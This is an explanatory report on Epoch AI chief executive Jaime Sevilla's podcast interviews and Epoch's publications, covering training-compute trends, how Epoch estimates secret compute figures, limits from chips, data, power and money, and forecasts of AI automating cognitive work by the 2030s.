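# Jaime Sevilla's interviews and talks, and Epoch AI's public communications

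## Sevilla, Epoch AI and where he has spoken

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who co-founded Epoch AI and is its chief executive. Epoch is a non-profit that gathers data on the inputs to AI systems, mainly computing power, and uses it to forecast how AI will develop. Since 2022 Sevilla has explained its findings on other people's podcasts, on Epoch's own podcast and in its newsletter.

Henshall (2024) profiled Sevilla for TIME magazine in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and earned degrees in mathematics and computer engineering at the city's Complutense University. In his first year there, he gave a talk on rationality and AI at his old school. Pablo Villalobos, a pupil in the audience, later became Epoch's first volunteer. In 2020 Sevilla began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen,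 where COVID-19 restrictions kept him indoors and gave him time to think about where the field was going.

Sevilla found that almost nobody was measuring the pace of AI. People argued about it in loose terms, even though the systems already existed and anyone could study them. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, an interview with the podcast's host Daniel Filan, he said that Epoch "was born out of my frustration" with this. The one precedent he named was OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute", which was based on only about 15 models. So he and Villalobos began a list of about a hundred important machine learning papers, recording the size of each model and the resources used to train it.

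The list became too much work for their spare time, so Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for volunteers. In February 2022 the group published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covered more than 120 models going back to the 1950s. Henshall's description of the data as including every significant AI model ever created is too generous. Epoch AI explained in a companion article that a system had to have historical influence, a clear advance on the state of the art or more than 1,000 citations, and admitted that it sometimes had to judge case by case. Even so, the sample was large enough to correct OpenAI's finding that the computing used to train leading models doubled every 3.4 months. The longer list gave a figure closer to six months.

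The volunteers met in April 2022, decided to become an organisation and picked the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI's founding announcement names seven people, with Sevilla as director. He appeared on the Towards Data Science podcast that month, and the programme notes, TDS's *Projecting AI progress from compute trends* (2022), still described him as an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. By June 2024 Epoch had 13 employees.

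### What Epoch counts

A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch's 2022 figures cover only the final run that produced the model, because developers seldom report the experiments and false starts that came before. Training compute also excludes inference compute, which is the computing used to run the finished model.

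The totals are so large that people in the field talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In Hear This Idea's *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*, a March 2023 interview, Sevilla put typical systems from about 2014 at 10^19 FLOP, DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo at about 10^20, and the biggest models at the time at around 10^24. The last figure is five orders of magnitude, or 100,000 times, larger than the first.

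Growth rates can also be expressed in orders of magnitude, and an exchange on AXRP shows why it helps to know which scale a speaker is using. Sevilla said that training compute was growing fourfold a year while hardware improved by about 35% a year, and called the first "five times greater" than the second. Filan asked whether it shouldn't be twelve times. Sevilla explained that he was thinking in orders of magnitude per year. A factor of four is 0.6 of an order of magnitude, and 35% growth is roughly 0.12. At 35% a year, hardware takes between four and five years to improve as much as training compute grows in one. Sevilla said most of the remaining growth in training compute came from companies spending more money.

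As methods improve, a model needs less training compute to reach the same performance. Epoch calls this algorithmic progress and measures it by how much the compute requirement falls each year. Sevilla told Filan that for language models it was falling about threefold a year. As an example, he said that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had just trained an equivalent of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000.

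The illustration suggests that better methods account for something like a twofold gain a year, rather than threefold. Cost fell 140-fold over five years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but part of that fall came from hardware, which improved by 35% a year. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, gave a rate nearer to twofold in the first episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, where he said the requirement falls by a little more than half every year. One anecdote with a guessed starting price can't settle which rate is right, but the difference matters, because five years at twofold makes 32-fold and five years at threefold makes 243-fold.

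### Estimating a figure that a company keeps secret

Epoch has two ways to work out the training compute of a well-documented model, both of which OpenAI had used in 2018. The first multiplies the number of operations the model needs to process one piece of data by the number of pieces it processed in training. The second multiplies the number of chips by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 10^14 operations a second for 100 days, would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

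The word "useful" matters here because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. In its 2022 work, Epoch AI often had to assume that a chip ran at 10% of its full speed, and sometimes had to guess the type of chip from the year of the paper. Where a paper gave enough detail, the team tried both methods on the same model to check that the answers matched.

Leading companies have since stopped publishing the details. Filan said leaks might help with some models, but pressed Sevilla on what Epoch could compare a frontier model with, since it is by definition ahead of the others. Sevilla answered by going through the estimate for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model in late 2023.

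Epoch first estimated Gemini Ultra's training compute from the hardware. Google had not said how it trained the model, but Epoch had reasonable guesses about how many TPUs (Google's own AI chips) the company could use and for how long. Epoch then made a separate estimate from the scores Google had published for Gemini Ultra on a series of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. For each benchmark, Epoch already had older models' scores and training compute, so it could extrapolate how much compute a model would need to match Gemini Ultra's score.

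Both answers were around 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Sevilla said the result was ultimately a guess and "could be off by a factor of five".

The main reason to take the figure seriously is that the two estimates agree even though they draw on different evidence. But each has a weak point. The hardware estimate depends on guesses about Google's chips. The benchmark estimate relies on the assumption that Google turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the developers of the older models. If Google's methods were better, Gemini Ultra would score higher than an older model trained with the same compute, and the estimate would be too high.

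A factor of five in either direction gives a range from 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That range includes 10^26, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order placed extra requirements on developers, so an official could not have used an estimate this uncertain to determine whether Gemini Ultra was above it. The error matters less for the long-run trend. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so a fivefold error moves a single model about 14 months ahead of the trend or behind it. This has little effect on a trend line fitted to many models over many years, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

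Epoch dates each model by its public release because outsiders rarely know when training began. This dating adds some further uncertainty. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies were testing internally might be two or even four times larger than those available to the public.

### Epoch's channels and his appearances

Estimates like this one go into public databases of models, chips and data centres. Sevilla points newcomers to the trends dashboard, a web page with the main growth rates. Epoch also publishes "data insights", short analyses of one finding each. One from June 2026, listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Longer research papers usually come with a blog post for less technical readers.

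The newsletter contains more argument, and Sevilla writes for it often. His staff page, Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla*, lists pieces on why GPT-5 used less training compute than the model before it (September 2025), whether AI companies can become profitable (January 2026) and whether demand for inference is outpacing supply (May 2026). Epoch AI was still publishing the newsletter in August 2026, when it released *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*.

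The podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, began in January 2025 with conversations between staff. Sevilla recorded the first episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, another co-founder. In March Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argued for four hours about how soon AI would match people, and in September Sevilla made forecasts with Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data. The next guests came from outside Epoch: the economist Phil Trammell in October 2025, the economist and former member of the European Parliament Luis Garicano in December, and the mathematician Daniel Litt in January 2026. Other Epoch researchers hosted Garicano and Litt.

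Staff departures may have contributed to the change. Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to found Mechanize, a start-up that builds data for automating work, and Erdil and Barnett have left Epoch too. The turn to guests was not complete, as three staff members discussed the future of AI testing among themselves in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* in May 2026.

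Sevilla's other recent outing was on Exponential View, the technology podcast of the writer Azeem Azhar. These are his main interviews and conversations since Epoch began:

| Date | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | TDS | Trends in training compute and what they imply for AI progress |
| March 2023 | Hear This Idea | Compute, data and algorithms as sources of progress |
| June 2024 | Henshall, in TIME | His background and the case for measuring AI |
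| October 2024 | AXRP | How Epoch makes its estimates, limits to growth, and risk |
| January 2025 | Epoch AI, *Epoch After Hours* | AI in 2030, bottlenecks and economic growth |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI, *Epoch After Hours* | Forecasts of AI progress to 2040 |
| February 2026 | Exponential View | The economics of AI |

He had been on Hear This Idea once before, to talk about quantum computing and the persistence of cultures.

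The numbers in these conversations are best treated as rough, partly because the transcripts contain errors. The Hear This Idea transcript gives the compute of a 2014 system as "two to the 19" operations, or about half a million. Sevilla plainly meant ten to the 19, which is some 19 trillion times more. In the opening of the January 2025 transcript, Erdil wonders how the world's many forces "average out into just Australia", but when the same remark appears later, it ends in "a straight line".

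Spoken figures can also be imprecise. In the September 2025 episode, one of the speakers describes a training run of 10^29 FLOP as a thousand times larger than current ones, then compares the jump to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was "10,000 times more compute, roughly". The episode doesn't explain the tenfold difference, but it likely comes from a change of baseline. In January, Sevilla had used 10,000 for the increase from GPT-4 to the end of the decade, and by September the largest models used far more compute than GPT-4.

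Another problem with that episode is that Epoch AI's transcript does not label its speakers. Sevilla introduces himself at the start, but after that the reader has to work out who is speaking from the conversation. One of the two says it would be no great surprise if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. This is probably Edelman, because the same speaker goes on to say "I'm not a mathematician", and Sevilla has a degree in mathematics.

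## How long training compute can keep growing

Sevilla's central claim is that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year and can continue to do so until about 2030. In the January 2025 episode of Epoch AI's podcast, he said this would lead to a model trained with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 took around 10^25 FLOP to train, so the largest training run at the end of the decade would take about 10^29. At fourfold annual growth, a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 takes between six and seven years, which is consistent with his date of about 2030.

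When Besiroglu asked how confident he was, Sevilla said he was pretty confident it could happen, "if there is the willingness to do it". His claim is therefore about what the supply of chips, data and electricity allows. Companies might still choose to increase training compute more slowly, or run out of money.

He used to expect this later. On Hear This Idea in March 2023, he described a simple projection in which training compute grew by about five orders of magnitude in ten years. He put the biggest models then at 10^24 FLOP, which gives 10^29 FLOP in about 2033. Part of the difference comes from that starting point, since GPT-4, released the same month, used roughly ten times as much compute. The projection also assumed that companies would hit a ceiling on spending. He agreed with his host that growth this fast can't continue forever, because it would eventually take more resources than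 the whole economy has.

### Where the growth comes from

Better chips account for little of this growth. The 35% annual improvement in chips that Sevilla quoted on AXRP leaves a factor of about three a year (4 ÷ 1.35) to explain. Most of that came from higher spending. Some came from longer training runs, which went from about one month to three over seven years, and some from doing part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than 16-bit ones.

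Newer figures show a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in the cost of training. The trend can therefore last only as long as companies can more than triple what they spend on a training run every year.

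Sevilla finds it harder to explain why the line is so straight. Filan had noticed that a story Daniel Kokotajlo wrote around 2021 about the years ahead put the training compute of 2024's best model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra. Sevilla said the question keeps him awake at night, and offered two guesses.

One guess came from an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Training at a new scale takes practice, and a company that jumps too far ahead may waste a very expensive run, so it scales up in steps and tests its methods at each one. The other guess is that companies benefit from waiting, because methods and chips improve so quickly that a dollar buys a better model next year than this year. Filan compared this to an interest rate in reverse. Sevilla recalled that a project to sequence human DNA in the 1990s lost to one that started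 years later with better technology. In the same way, a ten-year training run would lose to one that started in its final year.

Both guesses help explain why nobody uses far more training compute than the trend predicts, but not why compute grows fourfold a year rather than twofold, or why growth shouldn't slow if funding becomes scarce. The steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence that it will continue to 2030, and Sevilla's case depends on showing that no physical constraint will prevent it.

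### Chips, data and power

Filan asked when the world would run out of computers, and Sevilla did the calculation on air. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures about 90% of AI chips, was making around a million H100s a year. The H100, designed by NVIDIA, was then the standard chip for large training runs and could do 10^15 FLOP per second. If a year's output of H100s all worked on one model for 100 days, or about 10^7 seconds, they would perform 10^6 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^28 FLOP. This assumes that every chip runs at full speed throughout. At a third of full speed, the total is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

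Sevilla thought TSMC could plausibly raise AI chip production tenfold, because only about 5% of its advanced wafers went into NVIDIA's AI chips. The immediate shortage was of machines that package a chip with its memory. Ten million chips a year would allow 10^29 FLOP, and stockpiles and better chips might bring that to 10^30. He didn't expect anyone to get them all, since rival companies would divide the supply and use much of it for inference.

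By January 2025 Sevilla thought that all the AI chips on Earth could train a model of about 10^28 FLOP, and that the 2030 training run would need some 20 times as many chips. Besiroglu thought about ten times as many would be enough. He estimated the existing stock at perhaps 4 million H100 equivalents and said TSMC was expanding fast enough, at 30% to 60% a year. But tenfold growth in five years requires 58% a year, so only the top of that range is enough.

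The supply has since grown faster than that. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million, half again as many as the world produces in a year in Sevilla's calculation. Running at a third of full speed for 100 days, Colossus 2 could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 23 times as much compute.

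Sevilla told Filan that compute was a "taut" constraint and data was not. He put the text on the indexed web at 400 trillion tokens, where a token is about four-fifths of a word. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" scaling law suggests about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), so this is enough text to train a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that model would need 6 × (4 × 10^14) × (2 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which was five times what a year's supply of chips could do. He argued that if companies had more chips, they would find the data to go with them.

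He had sounded more worried in 2023, though the interviews differ mostly in emphasis. He told Hear This Idea that high-quality text, such as books and Wikipedia, would probably run out this decade, and lower-quality text in the next. But he also said that researchers hadn't yet had to try hard to get around the problem, because they could always pick a bigger dataset.

His own calculation leaves text a little short, since 5 × 10^28 is half of 10^29. In January 2025 he explained how companies might make up the shortfall. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute needs 100 times its data. A more thorough search of the internet might give up to five times more text, and training on the same text several times might give another factor of five. Together these make a factor of 25. The remaining factor of four has to come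 from images and video or from synthetic data, meaning text generated by models.

Sevilla was optimistic about synthetic data. A model can generate a hundred answers to a question, and a second model (or, in mathematics, a checking program) can pick out the best one to train on. Epoch AI's Erdil warned that a company that keeps only a small part of what its model writes will use most of its compute on generating data. In the work that followed AlphaGo, generating the data took about 100 times as much compute as training on it. Erdil hoped that synthetic data would be good enough for companies to need much less of it, just as people learn more from practising chess than from watching it. If he is wrong, companies that use synthetic data to make up for a shortage of text will need more chips. That would support Sevilla's view that compute is the binding limit, but it would also make 10^29 FLOP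 harder to reach.

Sevilla started from the 15 to 30 megawatts of power that a GPT-4-class training run needs and expected this to rise by a factor of 200 to 250. The factor is far below 10,000 because chips will do more computing per watt and longer runs will spread the same energy over more time. He gave the result as 5 to 15 gigawatts, although multiplying his figures gives 3 to 7.5 gigawatts.

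The larger range may still be closer to the truth. A factor of 200 to 250 requires savings of 40- to 50-fold. If runs become three times longer, the most he expected on AXRP, chips have to become 13 to 17 times more efficient between GPT-4 and 2030. By You's estimates, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled, an efficiency gain of about a third a year. At that rate, chips would become only 7.5 times more efficient in seven years, and the 2030 run would need roughly 7 to 13 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers arrived at 9 gigawatts by extending the growth of the largest machines.

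This is a lot of power for one site. The biggest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and Sevilla said that even the biggest smelters use only about two gigawatts. He suggested splitting a training run among several data centres on different grids. The optical fibre to connect them costs little compared with the chips, and Epoch calculated that the signal delay between the US coasts is manageable.

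### Does growth slow before 2030?

Sevilla and Edelman disagreed about the growth of training compute in their September 2025 conversation. Edelman thought it had probably fallen below fivefold a year. She argued that part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and that companies won't let runs get much longer than three to six months. A company that starts a run later can use better methods and chips, and it also needs time after the main run to turn the model into a product. Without further increases in run length, she estimated growth at 2.5- to 3-fold a year.

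Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters precisely to train giant models, citing xAI's Memphis cluster and its Grok models. Edelman replied that xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when the cluster had between 100,000 and 200,000. Grok 4 was Grok 3 with a smaller amount of further training. Sevilla said this moved him "a bit in your direction". But he pointed out that training runs had been getting only about 30% longer each year, so training compute growth shouldn't slow by much if they stopped getting longer.

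His division is correct, since 5 ÷ 1.3 is 3.8. Epoch AI's published estimates partly support each of his figures. In one, training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and dividing fivefold growth by 1.4 leaves 3.6-fold. In another, longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018, and removing a third of the orders of magnitude from fivefold growth leaves 2.9-fold. Epoch expects runs to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

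The disagreement over the growth rate matters less for 2030 than it seems to. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from mid-2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and 10^29 FLOP is 200 times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, companies will reach 10^29 in late 2028. If it grows threefold, they will reach it in the first half of 2030, and if it grows 2.5-fold, not until 2031. This may be why the two of them could disagree about the rate and still talk about 10^29 FLOP as the largest run of 2030.

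The trend since then is harder to interpret because the best models are no longer always the largest. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to follow the old pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which Sevilla helped to write, attributes the lower compute to a change in training methods. Companies used to spend about 100 times as much on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as on the post-training that follows. With new ways of training models to reason, $2 million of post-training and $20 million of pre-training could match the old split of $2 million and $200 million. OpenAI didn't yet have the data or the time to apply these methods at GPT-4.5's scale,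 so it used a smaller model.

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of fivefold a year would have multiplied it by 56. Because post-training was expanding too quickly to stay cheap for much more than a year, Sevilla and his co-authors expected growth to return to the old trend, "though perhaps not for long".

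Whether it did return is unclear. *Trends in AI* still gives fivefold growth in November 2026, but that is an average since 2020, and You notes that Epoch has limited data on closed models after early 2025. In mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch knew of, but companies may well have carried out larger ones without disclosing them.

The growth of data centres is easier to observe, and it supports Edelman. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. If that continues, by mid-2029 one site running at a third of full speed could complete a 10^29 FLOP training run in 100 days. Known plans are slower. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 6 million on the trend. At Hyperion's pace, a single site could complete the same run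 around the end of 2030. A run that lasts longer or uses several sites could reach 10^29 FLOP sooner.

Total supply is growing more slowly still. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a sixfold rise in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown since then, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between chip generations.

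Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. This fits Sevilla's claim rather well, since a few companies could keep up fourfold annual growth until about 2030 but would then find it very difficult.

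The chips used for training are also needed to serve customers. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Sevilla and Luke Emberson estimate that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. They calculate that the world's newest NVIDIA chips, running the large open model Kimi K2.6, could together produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, with longer requests lowering the rate. Demand at current prices could be between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. A shortage would therefore appear first in work with very long inputs, such as programming by AI agents.

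The demand figures are rough proxies, as Sevilla and Emberson admit, and supply may be doing better than they assumed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is still less than half of tenfold. When a company can sell everything its chips produce, each day of training costs it revenue, so it has a reason to keep training runs smaller than the hardware allows.

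### Whether companies can pay for it

A single training run of 10^29 FLOP looks affordable. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. A 10^29 FLOP run would use 200 times as much compute, and would cost roughly $14 billion to $22 billion if chip performance per dollar improves by 35% to 49% a year until 2030. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Building the data centres costs far more, and pays off only if the companies that rent them can earn enough.

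Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both claim that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next, bigger one. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests this claim on everything OpenAI sold between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model.

OpenAI's revenue was about $6 billion and the compute to serve users cost about $4 billion, a gross margin of around 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up almost all of the rest. The $2 billion of gross profit was also far less than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months, which left little time to earn more.

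Research can't be cleanly divided between models, and dividing it differently would change the size of the loss. Sevilla and colleagues thought it "very possible" that AI companies would become profitable, because revenue was tripling every year and OpenAI had barely begun to sell advertising. They put more weight on the trend than on GPT-5's losses. However, one of their own figures, OpenAI's 40% gross margin in 2024, counts against this view. Epoch discloses that it has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

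Sevilla discussed these results on Exponential View in February 2026. According to the programme's notes, *X-raying OpenAI’s unit economics*, the conversation covered possible paths to profit, the different strategies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and why the research had made some optimists more pessimistic.

According to You's figures in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly come close to $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter and, by Epoch AI's estimate, is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. These figures come from different months and leave out other costs, so they don't show whether Anthropic makes a profit. But they do show revenue growing at the sort of pace that made Sevilla and his co-authors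 optimistic. Recent revenue figures for OpenAI, the company they studied, are harder to find.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are also near a financial limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and said that even this would not meet demand. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of the year. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors. You calculates that once the leading developers have used up the spare supply, fourfold growth would require global spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thinks that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

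## When AI might do all cognitive work, and what would follow

Sevilla thinks companies could train a 10^29 FLOP model by about 2030, but he is much less sure what it could do. In 2024 Filan asked him on AXRP how much training compute it would take to build AI that could take over scientific work from people. Sevilla spread his guess from 10^26 to 10^36 FLOP, giving each factor of ten roughly the same 10% chance. For example, he gave a 10% chance that the requirement lies between 10^26 and 10^27.

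Companies had almost reached the lower bound by then, and their models plainly couldn't do a scientist's job. The upper bound comes from biology. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI by comparing it with the brain and with evolution, estimated that rerunning the evolution of humans would take about 10^40 FLOP. Sevilla said it might take 10^42 or 10^43 if evolution got lucky the first time. Anyone with that much compute would lack only the methods for using it. He set his own upper bound at 10^36 because engineers can probably do better than evolution.

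On this spread, a 10^29 FLOP training run has about a 30% chance of being enough. Sevilla didn't say whether his range already allows for algorithmic progress. If it doesn't, six years of threefold annual progress would make the 2030 run equivalent to one with about 700 times as much compute, and its chance would rise to nearly 60%. The rate of algorithmic progress matters about as much to his forecast as the growth of compute.

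### Why 2034

In September 2025, Sevilla asked Edelman when AI would be able to do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, which Epoch calls full cognitive automation. She said 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050, and he said 2034. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Sevilla is the one asking the questions, so it is fairly clear whose date is whose.

His date of 2034 is a modal forecast, the single outcome he thinks most likely. His median, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, is "potentially a decade later", because he sees more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Quoting 2034 alone makes him sound much more confident of an early date than he is.

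He called his reasoning very crude. He expected the model of 2030 to improve on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2, and so to solve open problems in mathematics and physics and write all the code that people now write. It would still be unable to do some cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of a strategic situation or pursuing a goal coherently for a long time, and he guessed that these would need about half of another such jump. The full jump is 10,000-fold in training compute, so half of it, in orders of magnitude, is a factor of 100. He thought companies might manage that by 2034 even if they built more slowly. The resulting training run would use 10^31 FLOP, exactly the middle of his 2024 range.

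The episode's comparison of a thousandfold increase with a 10,000-fold one is misleading here. The 2030 model would be a full jump beyond GPT-4 but would use only 200 times Grok 4's compute, so it would be a little over half a jump beyond the AI of 2025.

### Growth to 2030, 2035 and 2040

Sevilla and Edelman divide their forecast for the next 15 years into three periods. Until about 2030, companies keep scaling up AI quickly. AI takes over call centres, first drafts of contracts and much other entry-level work, AI companies earn several hundred billion dollars a year, and US economic growth rises from 2% to about 4%. From 2030 to 2035, scaling gets slower and harder, but AI comes to do all cognitive work, and growth reaches about 10% a year. After that, companies build robots in huge numbers. By the time the forecast reaches 2040, Sevilla and Edelman no longer trust it.

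Sevilla puts growth at no more than 10% in the middle period because so much work is physical. Epoch had estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely, and AI without robots can automate only those. His rule of thumb is that adding one percentage point to a year's growth means automating about 1% of tasks that year. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would therefore require automating about 8% of tasks a year, and the remote tasks would run out in less than four years. That fits his claim that 10% growth could continue for "a few years", but it couldn't continue for a decade without robots. In Epoch AI's January 2025 episode, Besiroglu and Erdil put the remote share nearer to 50%, enough for about six years at that rate. Edelman was less sure of the rule and thought AI might have to automate many more tasks before growth picked up.

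Epoch has also built a formal economic model of this process, called GATE, which Sevilla and eight colleagues published in March 2025, according to Epoch AI. GATE starts from the compute it would take to train something like a human brain, then adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario AI 2027.

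Edelman mainly objects to how GATE models investors, who it assumes weigh up the probabilities and spend heavily in advance. Real investors don't know whether to put billions or trillions into AI, so she expects them to look at current revenue and invest perhaps ten times as much. She also expects each tenfold expansion of infrastructure to take a year longer than the last. Sevilla, though a co-author of GATE, agreed that leaving out investors' nervousness had made Epoch's economic modelling "so aggressive".

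Her rule provides a rough check on 2034. Going from 10^26 to 10^31 FLOP takes five tenfold increases. If the rule describes compute itself, these take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 years from 2025, so the training run Sevilla has in mind would come in 2040. If it describes only spending, and chips keep improving by 35% to 49% a year, the run would come in about 2034.

In January, Besiroglu made a separate argument about robots. Output can be reinvested in more machines but not in more workers, because the population grows at its own pace. AI and robots that can replace people would remove this limit. Doubling both the machines and the workers would double output, and the additional researchers among those workers would find better methods, so output would more than double. Reinvesting it would make growth faster and faster. Besiroglu gave the example of an H100 chip, which costs about $30,000 and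 by some estimates computes as fast as a human brain. If it could do an ordinary office job, it would earn enough to buy another H100 in about a year.

Limited land, energy and minerals would eventually stop this growth. Erdil thought the economy could grow many times over before then, but he gave only about a 50% chance of explosive growth, meaning 30% a year, even once AI could do all physical and cognitive work. When he and Barnett discussed the same question in a later episode, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Barnett put the chance at 70% to 80%.

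Workers might not share in the growth. Erdil disputed economists' common reply to fears about automation, that people will always be relatively better at some task and so can earn a living by trading with the machines. He imagined an AI that uses 100 watts, as a person does, and does everything ten times better. Nobody would then pay a person more than a tenth of what that person needs to stay alive. People could still become richer as owners of land and capital. Sevilla compared them to an aristocracy living on inherited wealth, and worried that they might lose it, as aristocrats often have.

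### Whether better methods need more compute

Sevilla's scenario depends heavily on what limits algorithmic progress. Epoch estimated the rate of this progress at threefold a year, using models that other people had already trained. The researchers recorded each model's size, year, amount of training data and performance at predicting text, then fitted 14 different equations to the results. The equation they chose implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Filan recalled a margin of error from five to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

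The equation also treats an improvement as equally useful at every scale, which Sevilla called "arguably unrealistic". The transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to scale much better than the earlier recurrent networks, but a small model might do as well or better with the older design. The threefold figure could therefore be wrong for frontier models even if it is right on average. And if an idea helps only in large models, researchers have to test it in large, expensive training runs.

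Sevilla believes that computing power limits much of AI research. People at AI companies had told him that they don't hire more researchers because the newcomers would take computing time from those already there. He and Edelman agreed that, in the scenario they thought most likely, if growth in compute fell to a tenth of its current pace, algorithmic progress would slow by the same factor. Thousands of AI researchers would then have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on.

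If he is wrong, the years after 2030 would look very different. Sevilla argued that compute would still matter because AI scientists also need chips, so whoever has the most compute would make the most progress. But that is a weak reason to expect the whole field to move slowly. Edelman answered that once AI could replace AI scientists, superintelligence would follow "basically the day afterward", and that AI 2027 would be roughly right.

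*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would be speeding up Anthropic's progress about 1.7-fold.

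This counts against a strict version of Sevilla's view, in which extra ideas and faster programming hardly help. It doesn't refute what he told Filan, that AI researchers would speed up progress substantially, but much less than if ideas were the bottleneck. AI can also help a company waste fewer experiments, which Sevilla compared to having more compute. The better test will be whether the speed-up keeps growing faster than the supply of chips.

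### Robots

Sevilla expects the software for physical work to arrive well before there are enough robots to run it. Edelman was more optimistic, suggesting that AI could direct unskilled people through a phone or a headset to do skilled factory jobs, including building robots. Sevilla thought this might raise robot production by 50%, but not much more, because the number of machines in the factories would still limit output.

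To show how slow manufacturing is, he said that the world makes about 100,000 cars a year and that making as many robots might be a similar undertaking. The world actually makes around 90 million motor vehicles a year, 900 times his figure, so his example doesn't show that making 100,000 robots a year would be hard.

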